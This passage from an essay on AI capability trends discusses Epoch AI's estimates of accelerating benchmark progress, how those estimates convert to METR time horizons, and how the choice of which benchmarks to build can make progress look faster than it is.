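Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year afterwards, nearly double the earlier rate (90% interval 1.3 to 3.1 times). The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the rate at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for earlier models.

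A rate of 14 points a year works out to about 8 points in seven months, or 40% of the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. That could plausibly account for the improvement in reading clocks, since there is no sign that developers specifically worked on it.

The index can also be translated into time horizons. Ho and colleagues found that

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

fits METR's software results well, where C is capability on their original scale. Fourteen index points are about 0.59 units of C, so a year of general progress multiplies the horizon by nearly nine. This is a doubling every 3.8 months, almost the same as the estimate for computer use. Spillover could therefore explain most of the growth in computer use, if general capability helps there as much as it does in software. But the relationship may run the other way, because the index is itself an average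 of tests that developers have targeted, and dedicated training may be what allowed computer use to keep up.

General progress can't explain some other cases. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about one point higher than Opus 4.6 on the index, yet did much worse on MRCR. Claude Sonnet 5 scored about two points below Opus 4.8 but resisted browser attacks far better. Both skills evidently depend on how a developer trains a particular model.

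The faster growth may not extend to every domain either. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found it in three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. The exception was WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such conditions, though it had only about a year of earlier WeirdML results for comparison.

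### Benchmarks built where progress is about to come

All these rates come from domains that somebody chose to measure. METR warns that researchers may build benchmarks in domains that are likely to improve within months of publication, which would make progress look faster than it is overall.

Researchers have good reason to prefer testing subjects where models have just begun to succeed, because a test can't rank models that all score zero or have all mastered it. Those are also the subjects where reinforcement learning starts to work. Suppose half of all neglected domains will improve quickly next year, and researchers build tests for 80% of those but only 20% of the rest. Then four out of five new tests will show rapid progress.

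The benchmark tasks add to the bias. METR expects benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same domain, because benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train on. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, since most models still score near the bottom. A later jump in scores can then look like a bigger advance than it was.

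In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared time horizons estimated from the capabilities index with those that OpenAI and Google report for their own internal work. At 80% success, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios depend on how each company defines and times a task, but even a much smaller difference would matter to an employer.

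Some researchers choose tasks that they expect to stay difficult, such as the ARC-AGI-3 games and Epoch AI's board game. Models improved rapidly on both within months, so selection can't account for every fast case. But these are still games with rules and a score. METR points out that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend mostly on skills that its benchmarks hardly cover.
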